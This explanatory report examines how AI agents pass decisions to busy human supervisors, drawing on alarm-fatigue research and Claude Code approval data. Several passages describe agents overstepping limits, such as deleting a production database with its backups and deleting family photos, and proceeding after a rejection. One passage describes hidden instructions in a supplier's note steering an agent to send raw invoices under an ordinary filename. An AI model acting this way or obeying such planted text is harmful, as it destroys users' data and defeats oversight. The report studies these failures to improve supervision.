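# How AI agents should hand decisions to busy human supervisors

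## What a handoff is and what makes it a real decision

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using tools for work such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are familiar examples. Some agents work for hours on a single instruction. Agents sometimes stop to ask a person a question, and they report what they did at the end. A handoff is any point at which an agent passes a decision or finished work to a person.

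The person who receives a handoff is often the one who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this user must both get the work done and judge whether each step is accurate and safe. Few people do the second job full time. When Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, one described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Both are part-time supervisors, meaning they are responsible for an agent's work but give it only part of their attention.

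That isn't negligent in itself, since people delegate largely to free up their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and asks for structured human decisions at defined points instead.

### An hour's work on the company's files

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clean up the company's shared drive by removing duplicates and sorting the contracts by client, then goes into two meetings. Forty minutes later, the agent reaches a folder called "contracts_old" that holds 1,400 files. Of these, 1,340 are copies of files stored elsewhere, 60 exist nowhere else, and the drive has no backup.

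The *trigger* is whatever makes the agent stop, perhaps a rule about large deletions or the agent's own uncertainty about the instruction. It fails when the agent carries on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported failures between people and AI systems, including one very close to the invented case. A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another case, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

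If the agent does stop, its question has to reach the manager. *Delivery* fails when the manager doesn't see the notification or only has time to glance at it. A designer also has to decide what happens if the manager doesn't reply. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for shared work between people and agents, lets an agent ask a question in the middle of a task and attach a default answer that applies if no reply comes within a set time. For the old contracts, "keep the folder" is a low-risk default, whereas "delete it" would let the agent delete the folder because the manager missed a notification.

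The *content* of the message fails when it leaves out what the manager needs to know. A bare deletion command doesn't show that 60 files have no copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents damaging users' files, found that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31 of 290 reports. One such prompt was a request to run a setup script. It looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

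The next step is *judgement*. The manager may remember that the legal department still needs some of those contracts. This step fails when the person has the relevant evidence but does not use it or misreads it. In a programming experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews, participants found evidence of a planted error in 35 tasks but did not recognise what it meant in five of them.

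A *reply* fails when the available answers are cruder than the person's intention. A manager may want the agent to delete the copies, keep the rest, and leave the contracts alone until legal has looked at them, but the screen offers only Allow and Deny. Choosing Deny blocks one command and leaves the agent free to reach the same result with another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach.

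The last step is *resumption*, when the agent goes back to work with the person's answer. It fails when the agent's next actions don't match the person's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced approvals through the model, the software that runs it and the surrounding workflow. It found that some approved work never got done, and some workflows went ahead after the reviewer had chosen Reject. Agents also acted on stale approvals, whose conditions no longer held. On the shared drive, this could happen if a colleague saved a new contract into the folder while the manager was still in the meeting.

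### Approval requests, escalations and summaries

The agent can send the supervisor three kinds of message. In an approval request, the agent asks the supervisor to allow or refuse a stated action or plan before it happens. The request may cover a plan for the whole clean-up or just a single command or tool call. A request for a single command or tool call is called a permission prompt.

An escalation is the agent's choice to pass a question or decision to a person instead of settling it itself. An agent that asks "Do the old contracts count as duplicates?" is escalating, even though it has not yet proposed an action for the person to allow or refuse. Engineers sometimes use the word more broadly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as routing a decision to any higher authority, which may be another agent, and suspending the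 work until the answer comes. The person who receives an escalation has usually lost track of the task, so the message has to supply the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including at least the original goal word for word, the progress so far, the reason for stopping, a saved state from which work can continue, and a suggested next step clearly labeled as a suggestion.

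A summary reports finished work, and the supervisor accepts it, corrects it or tries to undo it. How much the supervisor can still change depends on what the agent has already done. If the manager first learns of the deletion from the summary, the 60 files are already gone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that when an agent asks about an irreversible step after taking it, the question is notification rather than control.

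Handoffs are only part of supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and watched it run. A manager who had written "never delete anything under contracts" at the start could have prevented the interruption.

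### When an answer counts as a decision

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review as a sequence in which the system pauses the action, shows the context, records the decision and resumes. The software can carry out every step correctly even if nobody has judged the action, as when a manager's phone buzzes during a colleague's presentation and the manager taps Allow without considering the request.

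As a working test, a supervisor has made a real decision if they had the evidence and time to judge the request, were able to refuse it, and would have answered differently if the request had been bad.

Most of the first part follows from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only under four conditions. The first is causal power, a real ability to change the outcome. A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, which includes being in a position to keep paying attention. Their example of a job that fails this condition is watching over autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth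 is fitting intentions, which a manager lacks if they mainly want their phone to stop buzzing.

Regulators have arrived at similar criteria. UK data protection law requires special safeguards for significant decisions about people that involve no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and step in while the outcome can still change. The guidance concerns matters such as hiring and benefits, but these criteria are not specific to them.

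The test has a second part because a person can have everything they need and still make no difference. If the manager would have tapped Allow whatever the message contained, the drive ends up as it would have without a manager. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to measure how much a human contributes to a system's outcomes. Their main example was autonomous weapons, and they found that the person's contribution is often small even when designers assign them major functions. Their model assumes that neither the human's behavior nor the machine's changes over time, so it doesn't account for a supervisor who tires.

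The test should apply to one kind of bad request at a time, because even a careful reader can miss a well-hidden flaw. The same manager may reliably refuse to delete contracts but have no chance of spotting a malicious line in a script. Rubber-stamping is narrower than failing the test, because it means approving without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. A careful reader who misses the malicious line has not rubber-stamped the request, though the approval gives no protection against that kind of attack.

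An approval log records only requests and answers, so when most requests are harmless, careful and careless supervisors leave nearly identical logs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Even where rules require a human click, it is weak evidence that the person considered the decision. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager has been trained to review every candidate's score, but only glances at the ones a tool has marked red before rejecting those candidates. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, even though a person made each one.

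Asking supervisors also doesn't establish whether they made a real decision. Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how well people think they checked) from behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the problem). Their 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks with such a defect, but fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The short Python tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the number of defects fixed is weak evidence about review in general. The mismatch between confidence and results is more informative, and the researchers could see it only because they had planted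 the errors.

### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent can hand off too many decisions or too few. If it asks about every file it moves, the manager must either leave the meeting or approve without reading. A long run of harmless prompts also dulls the manager's response to the next one, an effect known as habituation. If the agent asks about almost nothing, the manager learns of the deletion afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats these as a single calibration problem and calls it unresolved. Too many prompts can also lead to too few, because some users switch on a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

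Four measures help describe the trade-off. *Prevalence* is the share of requests that the supervisor should refuse. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of these bad requests that the supervisor catches. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of bad requests that the supervisor approves, which equals 1 − d. The *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless requests that the supervisor approves. The table applies these measures to four imaginary supervisors who each receive the same 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad (a prevalence of 3%).

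| Supervisor | Bad requests refused (of 30) | Harmless requests approved (of 970) | Detection rate | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request | 24 | 964 | 80% | 20% | 99.4% | 97% |
| Refuses at random now and then | 1 | 941 | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 970 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

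The first two supervisors have the same overall approval rate, though one stops 24 bad requests and the other stops one. If a fraction p of requests are bad, and a supervisor stops a fraction d of those and approves a fraction L of the legitimate ones, the overall approval rate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)L. When p is small, the first term is close to zero, so the logged approval rate depends mostly on how the supervisor treats legitimate requests and hardly at all on d.

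The last row shows why a low unsafe approval rate is not enough on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval interfaces, argues that an interface has not succeeded if it lowers unsafe approvals by prompting people to reject everything. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that review other models' work, distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting. Sensitivity rises with the gap between the refusal rates for bad and for harmless requests. The supervisor who reads refuses 80% of bad requests and 0.6% of harmless ones. The one who refuses at random refuses about 3% of each, and so fails the second part of the test.

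All four measures cover only the requests an agent makes, so the table omits bad actions it takes without asking. If an agent asks about a share q of its bad actions and the supervisor catches a share d of those, the supervisor stops q × d of all its bad actions. Suppose one agent asks constantly and covers 90% of its bad actions, but its worn-down supervisor catches only 20% of those. The supervisor then stops 18% of the agent's bad actions. If another agent asks rarely and covers 60%, a supervisor who catches 80% of those stops 48%.

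## Why people stop reading repeated alarms and warnings

A supervisor may catch most bad requests in the first few minutes and very few after a long run of harmless ones. Nurses, doctors and web users faced this problem long before coding agents existed, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals and security research. Hospital staff call it alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that the term has no agreed definition. A missed alarm can have at least four causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

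### Four explanations

After a long run of harmless signals, people respond less to them without deciding to, which is called *habituation*. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Habituation depends on the warning looking the same each time, so varying its appearance should slow habituation.

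People can also notice a signal but ignore it because it has rarely mattered before. This is a *learned response to low prevalence*. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports laboratory experiments in which most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. A new color or layout wouldn't help these people for long, because the alarms wouldn't be true any more often.

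*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Automation bias matters for agents because an approval request is a kind of suggestion. The bias doesn't depend on repetition, so it can affect even the first request of the day.

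The last explanation is *loss of situation awareness*. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People tend to lose it when they watch a system work instead of doing the work themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants complete a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. They report that participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure, and they attribute this mainly to participants shifting from active to passive processing. A manager who comes back from a meeting may read an agent's request with full attention and still not know which folders the agent has already merged.

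### Why most alarms are false

A good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor checks patients 10,000 times, and a patient needs help in 1% of those checks. If the monitor catches 95% of the real problems and wrongly sounds in 5% of the harmless cases, it will produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones.

- The 100 real problems produce 95 alarms.
- The 9,900 harmless checks produce 495 alarms.
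- The nurse therefore hears 590 alarms, of which 95, or about 16%, are real.

If b is the base rate of real problems, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). This share is the prevalence the nurse experiences. Making the monitor perfectly sensitive would raise it only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 28%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

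The same arithmetic applies to an agent that asks for approval whenever a rule flags an action as risky. If the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad, and the rule performs as well as the monitor, the supervisor gets 590 requests and should approve 495 of them.

Ignoring many of these alarms can be sensible. Checking alarms is worthwhile on average when the benefit of answering a real one, multiplied by the share of alarms that are real, is greater than the burden of each check. If 16% of alarms are real, the benefit has to be a little over six times the burden. If 1% are real, it has to be more than 100 times the burden. At two minutes per check, a nurse would then spend 200 minutes on checks for every real alarm, which leaves less time for other patients.

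Waiting before responding to an alarm can also be sensible. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so a nurse who waited half a minute could avoid most trips to the bedside.

But these odds describe the average alarm. Missing a cardiac arrest does far more harm than making a hundred unnecessary trips, so ignoring alarms is a good policy only if the nurse can tell which ones are serious.

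### Alarms in hospitals

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false.

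One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, and so heavily influenced the 89% average. The share of false alarms also varied by heart rhythm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is lethal, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, which is abnormally slow. A nurse who assumed that every alarm was 89% likely to be false would greatly overestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm was false.

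A true alarm may still need no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already ending each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Other alarms came from poorly chosen settings. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody changed the limit or turned down the alerts for the patient's persistent irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

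Drew and colleagues counted alarms, but Bonafide and colleagues (2015) also measured how quickly nurses responded to them, in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. By that standard, 12.9% of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they compared the nurse's response time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

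| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time in intensive care | Modelled response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. Habituation or learned odds could produce this pattern, but so could differences in workload or in how ill the patients were, which the study was too small to adjust for. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may simply be busier. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse down the corridor couldn't tell a loose sensor from a failing heart, and had to judge mostly by how likely an alarm was to be real.

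Staff in Swedish emergency departments slowed down much less. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. The median time to confirm a high-severity alarm was 11 seconds, and it rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour. For low-severity alarms, fewer than five extra alarms per hour added a second. Staff can confirm an alarm without going to the patient, so these times are not comparable with those from the children's hospital. Still, the difference between severity levels suggests that staff kept responding to alarms marked as serious, even when there were many others.

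### Repeated alerts to prescribers

With hospital monitors, it is hard to tell whether staff ignore alarms because of habituation or because they have learned how often alarms are false, since a patient who sets off many alarms exposes them to both repetition and false alarms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these explanations using three and a half years of electronic health records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

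Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. Each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. If habituation were the main cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have started high and fallen over the following months. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data to test showed this pattern, and it was a flu vaccination reminder, which would naturally become less useful late in the season.

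Overload and uninformative alerts explain these results better than simple habituation does, but six reminders are a small sample. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Clinicians accepted under 1% of the prescribing alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall. Almost a third of the alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 99.9% of the later ones, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted the first. An override can be reasonable, since a doctor who has already considered an interaction for a patient has little reason to consider it again. The researchers did not judge which overrides were appropriate, so the study does not show how often dismissing an alert put a patient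 at risk.

Some clinicians say they ignore alerts deliberately. One doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue from the hospital's ineffective alerts because staff didn't rely on them. Another dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because the alerts got in the way of what they had opened it to do.

### Attempts to reduce alarms

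If poor odds are a large part of the problem, removing useless alarms should help, but the evidence is weak for such an old problem. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies, most of them quality-improvement projects or observational research. In one, widening the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits to each patient. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. The review recommends combining several measures, but *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that the evidence doesn't show that combinations work better than single measures.

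In a randomised trial, *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) assigned eight hospital units either to continue as usual or to hold a short daily meeting about the patients with the most alarms. Staff could agree to stop monitoring a child, widen the limits or replace a sensor. The patients they discussed had 97 fewer alarms per day than those they did not. Alarm rates for whole units barely changed, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day. This fits the finding from San Francisco that a few patients cause a large share of the alarms. An agent's developer could similarly look for the few rules that produce most of the prompts, though the gain will be small if nobody does this regularly.

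Removing alarms can also remove protection, so a trial has to measure harm as well as noise. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomised 18 Australian wards to reduce or stop their use of alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Before the trial, hospital representatives decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed days. The researchers could narrowly rule out an increase that large when wards reduced their use of alarms. They couldn't rule it out when wards stopped using them, because the data were compatible with an increase of up to 3.68 falls. Many wards also missed their targets in some months, which makes the comparison less clear. The trial supports using a weak alarm less often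 but doesn't settle whether a hospital can safely stop using it.

### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss rare problems when they are actively searching for them, so reducing false alarms would not solve everything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked participants to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*. A person who almost never finds anything tends to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a find.

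Some of these misses may happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), participants could correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. They had often noticed the target just after pressing "no". *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) used more difficult images, similar to luggage X-rays, and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An undo button on an approval screen would therefore help supervisors who notice a flaw just after approving, but not those who never see it.

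Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cases, compared with 12% when the same cases were read in a set where half the patients had cancer.

A company that tests its supervisors on a batch of requests in which half are bad will therefore probably overestimate the share of bad requests they catch in ordinary work. This is one reason to mix seeded tests, which are known bad cases, into the real flow of requests.

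### Consent dialogs and security warnings

*Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) varied the wording and buttons of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary lowered the rate of consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. The paper concludes that users had grown used to dialogs that gave them no real choice, and responded out of habit to one that did. Habituation can therefore carry over from one program to another, so a new agent's first approval request may already look like something its user has accepted many times.

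Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android phones then showed before installing an app, which listed what the app would be able to do. They surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Attention alone would therefore not have been enough, because a person who carefully reads a permission they don't understand still can't judge it.

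People don't click through every software warning, although these two studies might suggest that they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

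The same kind of warning had very different results in the two browsers. Design probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered users' exceptions by default, so its users saw fewer repeats of the same warning, and the two browsers may have attracted different people. Clicking through is not always an error, since many certificate warnings come from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. The figures are still evidence that people do not always ignore warnings, since most users turned back when they saw one about malicious software.

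### What carries over to agents

The findings about odds apply directly to AI agents. A supervisor who keeps getting requests for harmless commands learns that Allow is nearly always the right answer, and on average they are correct. Repetition probably has a similar effect too, since an agent that asks about the same command in the same project each morning resembles software that warns a doctor every few months about a drug combination the doctor has already considered. The low-prevalence effect should also apply, but the percentages may not be the same because reading a command is a different task from finding a tool in a picture.

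The nurses' response times are harder to apply to supervising agents. A patient may go without treatment if a nurse ignores an alarm, but an agent normally waits for approval and leaves the files where they are. The greater risk is that an inattentive supervisor approves the request too quickly. Researchers who measured only response times could therefore mistake rubber-stamping for good supervision.

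An agent can also give a supervisor more information than an alarm can. An alarm reports a state, such as a heart rate above 130. The nurse who got a text reading "monitor" had no explanation and could not reply with a question. An agent writes its own request, so it can explain what it proposes to do, why, and whether anyone can undo it. The supervisor can also ask it a question before answering.

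An agent's explanation can strengthen automation bias. Unlike a heart monitor, an agent asks the supervisor to approve an action it has already chosen, and it can justify a bad action as fluently as a good one. An attacker may also have influenced that choice.

A request may also lack the evidence the supervisor needs, as an alarm can. Drew and colleagues describe a false alarm, probably caused by a patient brushing their teeth, in which six of the seven heart signals looked like a dangerous rhythm. The seventh was normal, but the bedside screen didn't routinely display it. With an agent, the missing evidence may come from several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv",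 and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a supervisor could read the whole request and find no reason to refuse.

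## How people respond to agents' approval prompts

The most direct evidence on how many bad permission prompts people catch from agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Hospital alarms and browser warnings offer only indirect evidence about these prompts.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

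Testers refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
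|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked only the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers refused just 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could produce this decline, and so could learning that dangerous commands are rare. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, since people who approve without reading get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. But repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved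 the command even near the start. Some may have already developed a habit of approving prompts in other software.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and anyone who assumed the test environment was disposable might reasonably have approved a command they would refuse at work. It is also unclear how many could read shell commands well, because Anthropic calls them developers in a chart caption and professional testers elsewhere. For these reasons, 13.6% could be too low an estimate for people protecting their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Bad requests in real use can look ordinary, so people might catch even fewer of them.

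Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that one person in seven reads every prompt or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could give approvals to the careful readers in the first case, but would have to change the prompts or the working conditions in the second.

The comparison with the automated reviewer has limits too. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company measured wrongly blocked commands separately. The planted command also didn't come from the agent's own work, so a model may have spotted it more easily than an action that goes slightly beyond the user's request.

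Anthropic published the experiment to support making automated review the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how carefully a group of testers reviewed commands, not how well a careful person can review them. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

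Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This shows that manual approval lets some serious mistakes through on real projects. The comparison is weaker evidence about which method is safer, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

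### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex and scrutinise plans more often. That may be right, but the rates could differ even if people read prompts and plans with equal care.

One reason is that a plan contains many choices. If a user objects to 3% of individual choices, and the objections are independent, the user will object to something in 1 − 0.97^16, or about 39%, of plans with 16 choices. Rejection rates could therefore differ thirteenfold without any difference in attention. This is only an illustration, because real plans vary in length and users don't reject a plan over every small flaw.

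Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. An agent writes its plan early, when it may have misunderstood the request, whereas many later commands carry out steps the user has already accepted. More is at stake in a plan, because a bad one can waste an hour of work, while a typical command may only read a file or run a test. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started the task and can revise the plan.

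Users may also see plans as their own responsibility and commands as the agent's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Other explanations do involve attention. People can read what the agent intends in a plan written in ordinary language, but even an expert can find a command hard to interpret. Plans are also rarer, so people have less chance to get used to them.

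Independent data confirm that people often step in at the planning stage. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to publish them. The step in which an agent finishes planning and starts work made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last tool calls before a user interrupted. These logs don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by planting the same flaw in a plan and in a single command, and varying how many harmless requests came before it.

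The 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since careful and careless users have almost the same approval rate when few prompts are bad. The tester experiment is better evidence of how much attention people pay because the researchers knew which command people should have refused.

The approval rate also leaves out actions for which users have switched prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run almost any program, including one that deletes files, so allowing one gives the agent nearly as much freedom as allowing any shell command.

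Some users go further and turn off some or all prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Someone who reads every remaining prompt may still supervise only a small share of the agent's risky actions.

### What developers say about their approvals

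Surveys can show which requests people believe they check, but not how many bad requests they catch. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some chose more than one answer.

About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything.

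About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same about unexpected requests. Because most commands need little thought, this is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but only if people can tell at a glance which requests need a careful look. The tester experiment gives reason to doubt that they can, since most testers approved a command that was both dangerous and out of place.

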